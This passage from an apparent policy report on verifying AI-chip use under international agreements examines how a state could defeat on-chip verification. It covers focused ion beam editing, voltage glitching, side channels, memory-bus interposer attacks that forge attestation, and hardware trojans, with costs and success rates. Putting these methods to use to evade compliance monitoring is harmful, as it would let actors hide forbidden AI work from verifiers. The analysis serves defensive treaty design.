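Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues, in *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation*, recovered a stored key by warming memory cells with a laser and measuring small changes in the supply current. They warned that all chips with SRAM, the usual fast on-chip memory, are in principle vulnerable to the same attack. Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive Data Extraction by Optical Probing of Scan Chains*, used circuits that manufacturers add for testing finished chips. These circuits make internal signals easier for both testers and attackers to observe.

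Mosavirik and Tajik report in *BackMon* that attacks with needles or electron beams still require removing silicon, while many laser attacks no longer do. A Verifier can therefore expect microprobing and circuit editing to leave physical evidence, but shouldn't count on optical reading to leave any.

None of these targets was an AI accelerator, and FPGAs and security chips are smaller or more regular. *Physical Fault Injection and Side-Channel Attacks on Mobile Devices* found that invasive ways of disturbing a chip had worked on simpler systems but had shown limited use against phone processors, at least in public. This is better evidence of the difficulty for university researchers than for states, which have larger laboratories and don't publish their successes.

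### Whether small features keep attackers out

Petrie argues that AI chips are harder to alter than these older targets. Below 7 nm, chip features are smaller than the resolution of the most common focused ion beam (FIB) tools, which use gallium ions, so an attacker would struggle to cut one connection without damaging another.

"7 nm" and "3 nm" are brand names for manufacturing processes and don't measure any particular part of the chip, which complicates the comparison. *All of Jonathan_H's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, gives spacings of 48 nm between transistor gates and 24 nm between wires for a 3 nm process. If a wire takes up half of that 24 nm, the attacker has to hit a target 12 nm wide and miss neighbours 12 nm away. Wires in the upper layers are wider and easier to hit.

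A gallium beam could resolve 10 nm as early as 1999, according to slides from the University of Cambridge. *Defense-in-Depth* says a newer instrument, the ZEISS ORION NanoFab, can make edits with a precision of 5 nm. On these figures, the best tools are precise enough to edit the finest wires, while common tools are only barely so. But the hole an ion beam makes is wider than the beam, especially when the hole is deep, and stray ions can damage nearby transistors. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (2023) finds that editing newer chips generally requires gentler beams that stay sharp, and describes research into other ion sources that could provide them.

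Chipmakers provide better evidence against Petrie's claim, since they have to debug their chips. Nvidia's job advertisement for a *Failure Analysis Engineer* describes using FIBs to modify circuits "at the transistor and interconnect level". Nvidia also runs a failure-analysis laboratory with laser probing, electron microscopes and nanoprobing, which places needles on individual transistors. *CAD Alignment Methodologies for Accurate and Reliable Optical Fault Isolation* (2025), by engineers from Nvidia and Synopsys, covers using lasers to find faults in chips built on processes below 5 nm. The engineers report that aiming the laser gets harder as features shrink, and that laser voltage probing is affected most, but they are still improving the method.

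The instrument maker Thermo Fisher Scientific serves the same market with Centrios, an editing system it says is for the most advanced logic devices. Neither this sales claim nor the job advertisement includes a success rate. Kirby and Gu, who work for the company, write that failure analysis on the newest chips poses significantly greater difficulties than any the industry has seen before.

A chipmaker's laboratory also has an easier job than a Prover. Its engineers have the design files and private test modes, and they may need only a few edited chips that run long enough for a test. A Prover may need thousands that run for years. In an agreement between the United States and China, access to the design files and test modes would give the United States an advantage in tampering with Nvidia chips, if Nvidia or its staff cooperated. China would have the same advantage with chips designed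 by its own companies.

Small features therefore probably rule out an attacker who rents an ordinary university FIB, but not a state. They do raise a state's cost per chip, though public estimates of that cost are poor. Jonathan_H thinks one edit would take less than an hour and probably cost under $1,000, with machine time at $100 to $350 an hour and about a day's preparation for a single chip. That looks like a minimum, because it relies on university rental rates and the preparation time comes from the work on 40 nm antifuses. Jonathan_H also places the H100 on a 3 nm process, but TSMC makes it on an older, 5 nm-class one.

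By this rough estimate, the cost of an attack depends heavily on how many edits each chip needs. If one edit per chip defeated the verification block, altering 10,000 chips would cost less than $10 million, and Ansari would be wrong that such attacks don't scale. If each chip needed 1,000 edits, as it might with checks spread across the silicon, machine time alone would cost $100,000 to $350,000 per chip, and altering all 10,000 would occupy 1,250 workstations for a year. Even a state that could buy the machines could not easily hide an operation of that size.

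### Packages, stacked memory and power from the back

Tarnovsky could afford to ruin chips while learning because they cost pennies each. A Prover that ruins 100 H100s this way loses about $3 million, based on past sale prices of about $30,000 each. A state can afford that, but under an agreement it would also have to explain 100 missing chips.

AI accelerators are easier to ruin because their packages hold several pieces of silicon. Stacks of memory sit beside the processor, and all of them rest on a layer that connects them. *Hyper-Integrated CAD Database for One-Shot EOTPR Fault Localization* (2025) reports that such dense packages make it substantially harder even to locate a fault. Petrie suggests that defenders take advantage of this by putting some security blocks in the logic layer of a memory stack, where other silicon covers them.

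Heat also makes it harder to read a running chip. An accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so an attacker who removes the cooler has to cool the chip some other way or run it slowly. The attacker may still be able to read a key from a slowed chip, since signing a report takes little power. Heat is a problem for defenders too. O'Gara and colleagues note that researchers have developed most tamper protection for small, low-power devices and haven't tested it extensively on AI chips.

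The largest change comes from moving the power wiring to the back of the chip. Chips like the H100 carry power and signals in the same wiring layers on the front. With back-side power delivery, manufacturers thin the silicon to almost nothing and cover the back with metal that brings in power. They do this for performance, but the metal also blocks infrared light and obstructs a focused ion beam (FIB), as Electronics360's *Debugging backside power delivery* (2025) explains.

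*Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data*, a conference paper from October 2026, concludes that laser voltage probing and photon detection will no longer work on such chips. Engineers are returning to electron beams, which need a clear line of sight to the wire, so they must cut a hole from the front through more than ten layers of metal without breaking anything the chip needs. The paper presents a method for choosing where to cut, using simulations and data from the chip's built-in test circuits.

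Laboratories are already finding ways around the back-side metal. *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (Senger, Posada and colleagues, 2025) describes a working procedure that Intel built to find faults in these chips. In *Effective Fault Isolation Beyond 2nm Programmable Logic by Dynamic ELITE* (2025), engineers from the FPGA maker Altera located faults on a 2 nm process by detecting heat from the transistors, and presented a new way to strip the back-side metal. The reverse-engineering company TechInsights, which doesn't make the chips it studies, measured individual transistors on an Intel processor with back-side power (*Intel Panther Lake 18A (16th Gen Ultra X7 358H) Transistor Characterization*, 2026).

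Finding a fault or measuring a transistor is easier than stealing a key from a running chip, and much easier than editing a chip that must keep working. So back-side power should protect well against the laser attacks that leave almost no trace, at least for some years, but less well against an attacker willing to destroy the chip. Electronics360 reports that designers are adding test access points to make up for the lost view from the back of the chip. These could weaken the protection, because an attacker could look for them too.

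Back-side power also does not protect chips that states already own. Intel has put it into production, while TSMC, which makes Nvidia's leading chips, planned to introduce it only with its A16 process, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers*. An agreement that covered today's data centres would have to rely on chips that lasers can still reach from the back.

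### Automated reverse engineering

Mapping a chip with 80 billion transistors by hand would take far too long, so the cost of reverse engineering depends on automation. The proceedings of ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis (ISTFA 2025)* include work on most of the steps, including a scalable way to strip large areas of a chip evenly for reverse engineering, AI software that picks out structures in three-dimensional images, and automated preparation of samples from 3 nm chips. Other contributors used language models to plan failure analysis.

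A Prover needs to map only the verification block and its connections, so these tools could shorten the months that Tarnovsky spent on preparation. They would also help a Verifier check a chip for hidden changes. In the cost model they mainly reduce *F*, the cost of developing an attack, which a state could probably afford anyway. Automating the edits would matter more because it would reduce *c* on every chip. The hour or so of skilled work per edit accounts for much of the expense of chip-by-chip tampering.

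## Inducing faults and stealing keys from a working chip

A Prover can also defeat a verification block without cutting into the silicon. It can disturb the chip to cause an error that benefits the Prover, or steal the key that signs the chip's reports by observing its power use or memory traffic. These attacks cost far less than circuit editing, and some take only minutes. An inspector who later imaged the chip would find its circuits unaltered.

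### How a brief disturbance defeats a check

A chip works correctly only within certain ranges of voltage, clock speed, temperature and electromagnetic field. If the voltage drops for a few microseconds, a processor may store a wrong value, garble an instruction or skip one. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, explain how skipping one instruction can defeat a signature check. The check often ends in a single instruction that sends the processor to an error routine if the signature is wrong. If the processor skips that instruction, it carries on as though the signature were valid.

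Attackers can cause such faults with voltage drops, laser light or electromagnetic pulses. The equipment for voltage drops is the cheapest. Lasers and electromagnetic pulses can target a chosen part of the chip but need more elaborate equipment.

Most attempts to induce a fault fail, because the disturbance has to coincide with the right instruction and be strong enough to cause an error without crashing the chip. Even identical attempts have different results. If each attempt independently has a chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

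Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, made about 1,100 attempts an hour on an AMD server processor, and about 0.13% of them succeeded. At that rate, the chance of at least one success within an hour is about 76%. This is approximate, since their successes weren't spread evenly over time, but it shows why a low success rate is little protection if the attacker can keep trying. Bittner and colleagues point out that a fault that works 1% of the time, at hundreds of attempts a second, is more useful than one that works 10% of the time at three attempts a second.

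Designers can make the chip check twice, or make it wait a random time before checking so that the attacker doesn't know when to strike. Using the AMD figures, and supposing that the random delay has 100 equally likely lengths, the average time to a success would be:

| Defence | Average time to a success |
|---|---|
| One check at a fixed time | 42 minutes |
| One check after a random delay | 3 days |
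| Two checks at fixed times | 22 days |
| Two checks, each after its own random delay | About 600 years |

The last figure is too optimistic to rely on because it assumes that the attacker needs a separate lucky fault for each check. One fault might corrupt a value that both checks use. The attacker might also recognise the start of a check from the chip's power use and time the disturbance to hit it. Buhren and Krachenfels recommend repeated checks among other software defences, but note that no model covers every possible fault.

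A detector that responds to attacks could do more, because the attacker could no longer keep retrying without consequence. Suppose a detector notices only one disturbance in ten, but erases the chip's keys when it does. The attacker needs nearly 800 attempts on average to succeed and gets about ten before losing the keys, so the attack would work on only about one chip in 86. A Prover who needed 10,000 working chips would have to attack about 860,000, which would be impractical.

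Nvidia has patented a detector in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor each other's voltage. But both research teams warn that a given detector might not recognise disturbances of every shape, and a state with spare chips could search for one it misses. Detectors also have to tolerate normal fluctuations. Bittner and colleagues note that large processors are harder to protect than smartcards because they draw more power through a more complicated supply. If an AI chip erased its keys whenever a heavy workload made the voltage dip, an honest Prover would keep losing chips. Petrie chooses a milder response, in which the detector only resets the chip's remaining usage allowance. This design relies on an attacker having to fault thousands of separate circuits.

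### Attacks on AMD and Nvidia processors

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor that acts as their root of trust. It manages SEV, a feature that encrypts a customer's virtual machine so that the data centre's staff can't read it, and it signs the attestations. Buhren and Krachenfels disturbed its voltage while its permanent boot code was checking that a key in the firmware belonged to AMD. After a successful fault, the boot code accepted the researchers' own key and ran their software.

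The attack worked on all three generations of AMD processor that supported SEV in 2021. The equipment cost about $42. Success rates ranged from 0.13% to 0.20%, and the average wait was between 13.5 and 46.5 minutes. The researchers prepared the newest processor for attack in under four hours, after which the equipment could run unattended.

The researchers then extracted the secrets from which the chip derives its signing keys. AMD had tried to limit the damage from such a theft by tying its newest keys to the firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret *s*₂₅₅ and repeatedly applies a one-way function *H*, so that *s*₂₅₄ = *H*(*s*₂₅₅), *s*₂₅₃ = *H*(*s*₂₅₄) and so on. Firmware version *v* receives *s*ᵥ. Someone who steals *s*₅ can calculate the keys for older versions but not for version 6, so an update should make the stolen secret useless. But the researchers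 could give their own software the highest version number, so the chip gave it *s*₂₅₅, from which they could calculate a valid key for every version.

They suggest deriving each key from a fingerprint of the firmware instead of its version number. An attacker's software would then receive only a key tied to itself, which no Verifier would accept. But every update would change the key, even one unrelated to security. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

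In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the same root secret from EPYC Milan, the newest of the three generations, using software alone. AMD had stopped software from reading the fuses that hold sensitive values but had not properly stopped it from writing to them. With the secret, Shen and Qin could forge attestations for any firmware version. They reported the two parts of the attack to AMD in January and April, and have published all the code. For a Prover who owns these processors, the attack is a class break that costs almost nothing per chip.

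Bittner and colleagues attacked Nvidia's Tegra X2, an embedded chip introduced in 2016 and used in Tesla's Autopilot and Mercedes dashboards. They found a hidden loader, left over from factory testing, that would run any code it received. Fuses disabled the loader in finished products, but a well-timed voltage drop made the boot code evaluate the fuses incorrectly and open it. Their automated search first succeeded after about eight hours. Once they knew the right timing, they usually succeeded within two seconds. They could then read the protected boot code and the keys for decrypting later boot stages.

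Nvidia reproduced the attack. The company said all newer Tegra chips had countermeasures, and suggested that makers of existing devices cover sensitive parts of the circuit board with resin and metal shielding. Bittner and colleagues reply that an attacker could move the chip to a board built for the purpose. The Tegra result is therefore weak evidence about today's data-centre GPUs, which may have better protection. But it shows that Nvidia shipped a root of trust without defences that smartcard makers had adopted around 2000.

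At four hours a chip, as in the AMD case, preparing 10,000 processors would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 technicians working for a year. It would take less labor if the equipment did most of the searching. Ansari's argument that attacks on individual chips don't scale would therefore fail for this generation of server processor, though it may still hold for AI chips with good detectors.

These attacks can leave traces on the circuit board, such as soldered wires or missing capacitors. A Prover that needs the fault at every start-up has to leave a device in the machine to cause it. Buhren and Krachenfels note that their device would fit inside an ordinary server, where an inspector could look for it. But a Prover that wants only the key can extract it on a workbench and then put the chip on an unmodified board.

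### How far one stolen key reaches

A Prover with a chip's attestation key can sign false reports on any computer, even in answer to a fresh challenge. The damage from one stolen key depends on what the Verifier checks. A cloud customer may check only that a genuine, up-to-date chip is running the customer's software, in which case the Prover can use one key to vouch for any number of unprotected machines. A Verifier with a register of individual chips would notice 10,000 machines sharing an identity, so the Prover would have to steal 10,000 keys. A register helps most when extracting each key is slow or likely to ruin the chip.

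Side channels are one way to get the key. Signing is arithmetic on a secret number, and the calculation's time, power use and radio emissions can vary slightly with that number's digits. An attacker who measures these over enough signatures may be able to work out the key, as happened with some certified security chips. Designers respond with code that takes the same time whatever the key is, and with circuits that even out power use.

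Processor makers leave much of this work to software developers. AMD's security bulletin *TDXRay* covers software that traces a protected program's memory use. It describes these techniques as already known and outside the protections AMD claims for SEV-SNP, the newest version of SEV, and recommends that developers write constant-time code.

Keys in a GPU's memory can also be stolen. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how software can gain access to all of an Nvidia GPU's memory by causing errors in it. In 1,000 trials, the researchers recovered another program's private key 44 times, although each key stayed in memory for less than a millisecond. The keys were temporary ones from a cryptography library on a desktop or workstation GPU, so the result doesn't show that anyone can take the GPU's own attestation key, but it is a reason to keep that key out of general memory.

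### The memory attacks of autumn 2025

Servers keep most of their data in memory modules that plug into slots beside the processor. Confidential Computing encrypts the data before it leaves the processor, so someone who taps the connection to memory should see only scrambled values. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Intel sells two versions, SGX for parts of programs and TDX for whole virtual machines, while AMD sells SEV-SNP.

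Lee, Jung and colleagues had already tapped the memory bus in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*, learning secrets from the unencrypted addresses a processor requested. Their setup cost around $170,000, so companies that relied on TEEs could argue that such attacks needed expensive laboratories.

Three attacks published in September and October 2025 invalidated that argument. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

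| | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | KU Leuven, Birmingham | Georgia Tech, Purdue | Georgia Tech, Purdue |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer type |
| Equipment cost | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Products attacked | Intel SGX, AMD SEV | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Main result | Access to protected memory | Theft of an SGX attestation key | Theft of an Intel key that certifies attestation keys |

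All three attacks exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data at the same address always produces the same scrambled value. An observer can learn which scrambled values correspond to which steps of a calculation, and so recover a key without breaking the encryption itself. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, while Battering RAM alters it, making two addresses lead to the same place in memory so that an attacker can reach data that should be off limits. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly defeats confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly defeats integrity, the guarantee that nobody has changed the data.

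For verification, the worst result is the theft of Intel's keys. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) took a certification key from a machine that Intel's system rated fully up to date. With it they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any report. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they forged a report with nonsensical contents that passed at Intel's highest trust level.

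The AMD result was narrower because Chuang and colleagues recovered signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine but didn't report extracting AMD's attestation key. They recovered the signing keys even though the software used constant-time code and the processor had a new feature for hiding encrypted data from other software. Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that SGX and TDX keep their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can expose them. AMD's separate secure processor has its own internal memory, which an interposer on the main memory can't observe, although voltage faults had already compromised that processor in 2021.

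Once the equipment is ready, the attack takes three minutes according to Schneier (2025), *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, and about 15 according to the forum post. Schneier adds that the attacker must also control the operating system's kernel, the program that manages the whole machine. That would be a serious obstacle for a burglar, but a Prover already has this control because it installs its own operating system. KU Leuven says that an attacker with access to the motherboard can use Battering RAM without leaving any trace, so an inspector would have to find the interposer while it was still in the slot.

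### How Nvidia's GPU attestation failed

Attestation for an Nvidia GPU currently also depends on the CPU beside it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a setup in which an Intel CPU signs a report on the software in the virtual machine, the GPU signs a report on itself, and an outside party checks the two together. The CPU's report is therefore the main evidence of what software controls the GPU.

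Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's report with their stolen Intel key. They could then present a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer as if it came from their own. The combined evidence passed verification, while the work ran without any TEE protection. They demonstrated this on two applications built with Dstack, a toolkit for running programs inside TDX.

The attack worked without breaking the GPU or its key, because nothing reliable tied the GPU's report to the machine that presented it. Under an agreement, a Prover could use the same trick to pass off reports from one compliant GPU as coming from others doing forbidden work. A Verifier with a register of chips could limit this by refusing to count the same GPU twice, but it would still need a way to tell whether the work in question had run on that GPU.

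An interposer probably can't expose the GPU's own memory in the same way, because that memory sits inside the package and has no slot. But outsiders can't easily judge how well the rest of the design would resist attack. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that public information about it was fragmented and incomplete, and that only one component, a kernel module, was open source. For some parts, the paper could offer only informed speculation. The lack of published attacks on a design is weak evidence of its strength if few outsiders have been able to examine it. A rival state deciding whether to trust the design would have the same difficulty.

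### Why vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel and AMD had never promised to stop these attacks. Intel's announcement on the results, *TEE.fail* (2025), says they don't change the company's earlier statement that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

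The exclusion makes commercial sense because the vendors designed server TEEs for guarded data centres, and stronger protection reduces performance. Intel's older SGX for personal computers changed its encryption with every write, which prevents this kind of attack, but it could protect only 512 megabytes. Server customers wanted up to a terabyte, about 2,000 times as much, so Intel adopted simpler, deterministic encryption.

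Intel, AMD and Nvidia exclude physical attacks from what these products protect against, but Wombatech (2025) reports that the marketing of all three recommends them for servers at the edge of a network, which are often in remote places where physical access is a leading threat. HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, told Wombatech that customers may not know about this exclusion.

Some customers have already relied on TEEs to guard against the machine's owner, much as a Verifier would. Chuang and colleagues studied blockchain networks that let anyone join with a machine that passes attestation, wherever it is. One was BuilderNet, which uses TDX to keep its operators from seeing and exploiting users' trades. The researchers showed that a dishonest operator could extract secrets and trade ahead of users without being detected. Like a Prover, the operators had the hardware and a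 motive to cheat, but their budgets were far smaller than a Prover's.

New research on AI attestation often keeps the vendors' exclusion. *PAL\*M* (2026), a scheme for proving properties of large generative models, assumes that the Nvidia H100's hardware is trustworthy and excludes memory interposers and swapped GPUs. These assumptions are reasonable for a company that rents guarded servers. But a treaty that adopted such a scheme unchanged would rely on the Prover not to install an interposer or swap a GPU, which are two of the easiest ways for a Prover to cheat.

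### Repairs in 2026

Intel can't repair the current processors with an update, because the encryption engine is part of the silicon. Chuang and colleagues expect memory attacks to remain practical for the foreseeable future. As of 2026, Sakurai also considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

Most of the new defences therefore try to establish who has custody of the machine. In Sakurai's design, an organisation such as a cloud company signs a certificate for the unique identity number of each of its processors. A customer checks that the number in the attestation matches a certificate from an organisation it trusts. The check takes only a few milliseconds and works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs. Intel has proposed a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner signs for its own machines. Some blockchain networks have started to accept only processors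 in known cloud data centres, or only those on an approved list.

All of these schemes assume that whoever has the machine is honest. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the endorsing organisation's machines. That assumption is sensible for a bank that wants to know its data is in a reputable data centre, but a Prover would be signing a promise not to attack its own hardware. The certificates would be more credible if an international inspectorate issued them and controlled access to the machines, although the agreement would then depend more on the inspectors' guards than on the chips.

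University researchers defeated up-to-date attestation with less than $1,000 of equipment. A treaty-grade threat model includes far better-funded attackers, and RAND's most capable one has a million times that sum. On this evidence, a Verifier could not accept current attestation as proof of anything a state had a strong reason to falsify, which supports Baker and colleagues' doubts about relying on existing security features. Attestation could still catch careless violations.

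A purpose-built verification block could avoid some of these weaknesses. It needs to protect a key, a small program and a few counters, all of which could stay inside the chip and never cross a connection that someone can tap. Even if it needed outside memory, 512 megabytes would be plenty, so designers could use the stronger encryption that Intel gave up. They could also add fault detectors and tie the GPU's identity to its reports. Protection is harder if the block has to examine the AI workload, because it must then rely on data from a much larger memory. Protecting that memory brings back the slowdown that led Intel to weaken its encryption.

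## Hardware trojans inserted during design and manufacture

A state that helps make AI chips can weaken the verification block before the chips leave the factory. It then doesn't need to open or disturb the finished chips, and a change made early enough will be in every chip of that design, so the cost per chip *c* in the cost model falls almost to zero.

*Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) reported that nobody had yet found a hardware trojan in a real product. The detailed evidence comes from researchers who designed their own trojans and then tried to find them.

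### Where someone could insert a change

Chip designers describe most of a circuit in code and buy other parts ready-made. Design software turns the code into logic gates and then into a layout, a file with the position of every transistor and wire. The foundry (the factory that makes the chips) uses masks made from this file to print each layer onto silicon wafers. Other companies may package the chips and mount them on boards.

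| Stage | Who could insert a change | Chips affected | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed circuit designs | The supplier | Every chip that includes the circuit, perhaps from several companies | The chip's designers, if they can read the source |
| In-house design | An employee or a hacker | Every chip of the design | Colleagues who review it |
| Design software | The software's maker, or someone who alters it | Every chip designed with it | Engineers who check the result with independent software |
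| Layout and handover to the foundry | A layout contractor, or someone who intercepts the file | Every chip made from the file | The designer, by comparing the foundry's copy with the original |
| Masks | The mask maker or a foundry employee | Every chip printed with those masks | An inspector who images finished chips |
| Wafer processing | The foundry | Anything from one wafer to a whole production run | An inspector who images chips from the right wafers |
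| Packaging and delivery | The packaging company or a distributor | Single chips or batches | An inspector who opens the package |
| Board assembly | The board maker | Single boards or batches | An inspector who compares the board with a reference |

A trojan inserted early reaches the most chips, but it has to get past the designers' simulations and reviews. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) point out in *A2* that a change at the foundry faces far fewer checks. An attacker at the foundry would find it harder to tell which wire carries which signal, because a layout file shows shapes without names. But standard industry software can recover the circuit from the layout, and an accomplice at the design company could identify the wires.

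A foundry could also alter only part of its output. A standard wafer holds roughly 60 chips the size of an H100, so a few hundred altered wafers would be enough for 10,000 working chips. If the rest of the run were clean, an inspector would have to sample an altered wafer to find the trojan.

A state can insert a hardware trojan without owning the foundry. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that a single employee with access to the layout files could swap one standard circuit element for another, and that normal production would carry the swap into the silicon without anyone else's help. An intelligence service that recruited such an employee would have much of the access of a state with its own foundry.

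Distributors are a weak point too. In 2010 US prosecutors charged the chip broker VisionTech with selling fake chips, many of them meant for systems such as train brakes and missile controls. The motive was money, but a state could use the same route to deliver altered chips.

### Triggers, effects and the tests that miss them

A trojan has an effect and usually a trigger that keeps the effect hidden until the attacker wants it. The trigger could be a rare sequence of inputs, a count of events, a date or a temperature. Some trojans have no trigger and are always active. The effect might be to change what the circuit does, leak a secret, wear the chip out early or switch it off.

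In a verification block, a Prover would probably want a trojan that makes the operation counter miss operations, makes the license check always pass or exposes the signing key. The Prover could easily trigger it, because the Prover chooses the programs that run on its chips. A foreign seller would be more interested in leaking data or disabling the chips in a crisis, and would have to send the trigger to the chips through a software update or a network message.

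Factory tests are designed to find manufacturing defects. Test software generates inputs that exercise as many of the gates in the design file as possible. A gate added at the foundry isn't in that file, so the software doesn't generate inputs specifically to exercise it. The extended version of Becker and colleagues' paper (2014) gives this as the main reason functional tests are inefficient at finding trojans.

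Trying more inputs doesn't help much against a well-chosen trigger. If a trojan responds to one particular 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A trojan without a trigger is easier to catch, as long as testers check what the chip should refuse as well as what it should do. For example, testers would catch a license check that approves every license only if they tried an invalid one.

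Testers can also compare a chip's power use, timing or heat with those of a chip they know to be clean. Becker and colleagues report that the smallest trojans these comparisons can typically find are about 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, a trojan of fewer than 8 million transistors would probably escape detection even at the more sensitive end of that range. The method also requires a clean chip, which the testers may not have if the trojan is in the masks.

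### Altered doping in a random number generator

Manufacturers control how silicon conducts by doping it, which means adding traces of other elements. A transistor needs two kinds of doping, each in the right places. Becker and colleagues designed trojans that swap the two kinds in a few transistors, so that a gate's output is stuck at 1 or 0. The trojans add no wires or transistors and don't change the outlines of the existing ones.

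Their main target was a design based on the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. In simplified form, it produces each random number *r* by encrypting a 128-bit value *c* with a 128-bit key *K*:

*r* = AES_K(*c*)

Since *K* and *c* are random and secret, an attacker has one chance in 2¹²⁸ of guessing *r*. The trojan fixes all of *K* and all but *n* bits of *c*. Anyone who knows the fixed values has only 2ⁿ possibilities to try, or about 4.3 billion if *n* = 32. To everyone else the output still looks random, because AES, a standard cipher, produces very different results from inputs that differ in only a few bits. With *n* = 32, the output passed a suite of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency.

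Intel's design also tests itself whenever it powers up, by processing a known input and comparing a 32-bit checksum of the result with a stored value. Becker and colleagues calculated that an attacker would need about 2 billion simulated attempts on average to find fixed values that give the right checksum. The self-test wouldn't look broken, because it would still catch ordinary defects.

Intel had left out the usual test connections because attackers can use them to read secrets, as Kiyan and colleagues later did on other chips. This left the self-test as the only functional check on the generator. A verification block would involve the same tradeoff, since test connections that help an inspector look for trojans also help a Prover look for keys.

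This kind of trojan would undermine one of the better protections against a dishonest factory, which is having each chip generate its own secret key so that the factory never has a copy. If the block derived its key from one such random number, anyone who knew the fixed values could test all 4.3 billion candidates against the chip's public key in about 12 hours, at 100,000 a second.

In a second example, the researchers altered two gates in an encryption circuit designed to stop attackers from learning its secrets by measuring its power use. The circuit still produced the same results, but its power use now revealed the key to anyone who knew what to look for. The altered circuit resisted several common power-measurement attacks as well as the original did, so an evaluator who tried only those attacks would have found no difference.

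Becker and colleagues simulated these trojans but didn't manufacture them. They also assumed that microscopes could not reliably reveal altered doping. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues disproved that assumption in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They built a chip that used the same principle to hide its function, and could see the two kinds of doping with either an electron microscope or a focused ion beam.

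Doping is harder to check across a large chip than on one test chip. Dorschel and colleagues expect uniform images of that quality across a whole chip to be expensive and difficult to obtain. A Verifier could limit the cost by checking the doping only in the verification block, starting with its random number generator.

### A trigger built from one small analogue circuit

Yang and colleagues added their trojan to an open-source processor, the OR1200, and had the chips manufactured on a 65 nm process. The trojan occupies less than 0.08% of the chip and sits in the empty space that designers leave between circuits.

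The trigger is a capacitor, a component that stores charge. Each time a chosen wire switches, the capacitor takes a little charge from it. If *V* is the supply voltage and *a* the share of the remaining gap that each switch closes, then the capacitor's voltage after *k* switches, ignoring leakage, is

*V*ₖ = *V* × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*k*)

With *a* = 0.1, for instance, the voltage passes half of *V* after seven switches. The charge leaks away within microseconds, so occasional switching never fills the capacitor, but a program written for the purpose can switch the wire fast enough to do so. When the voltage passes a threshold, the trojan changes the bit that determines whether a program has full control of the machine.

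On average, the manufactured triggers needed between 7 and 14 switches to fire, depending on the version and the switching speed. The attack worked on all ten chips the researchers tested, at temperatures from −25 to 100 °C. Five ordinary benchmark programs, chosen to use different parts of the processor, didn't set off the trojan. Its power use was well below the normal fluctuations, and it delayed the chosen wire by only about 1.2 trillionths of a second.

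A counter built from ordinary digital gates could do the same job, but the researchers' digital version needed 91 gates and almost a hundred times the area of the analogue one. Digital simulation software treats every wire as either 1 or 0 and ignores stored charge, so it wouldn't reveal the analogue version.

A Prover could use such a trigger to stop an operation counter whenever a secret pattern appeared in its workload. The Verifier's own test programs would almost certainly never contain the pattern.

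Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off that helps the Verifier. Altered doping is hard to see, but it can only modify existing circuits, which makes a complicated trigger difficult to build. Functional tests are more likely to expose a trojan that lacks such a trigger. Their own trojan has a good trigger, but it adds a circuit and wires that are absent from the layout file. *T-TER* (2019) proposes routing wires so that tampering with them is evident, which would make such additions harder to hide.

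### Comparing manufactured chips with their design files

Images can reveal a trojan whether or not anyone triggers it. In 2023, Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well this works on four chips made on different processes (*Red Team vs. Blue Team*). They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one researcher edited the design files to create ten differences between each chip and its file. The rest of the team had to find these differences without knowing where they were. In each chip, four differences imitated an added logic cell (a small group of transistors that performs one simple function), and six imitated a replaced one.

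The team removed silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layer with an electron microscope and used software to compare each cell with the file.

| Process | Cells on the chip | Changes planted | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 | 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
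| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 10 | 7 | 360 | 36 hours |

The software found all 16 added cells, which is encouraging for detecting trojans like Yang and colleagues'. However, the test used random positions, and an attacker would choose the hiding place more carefully. The software's three misses were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

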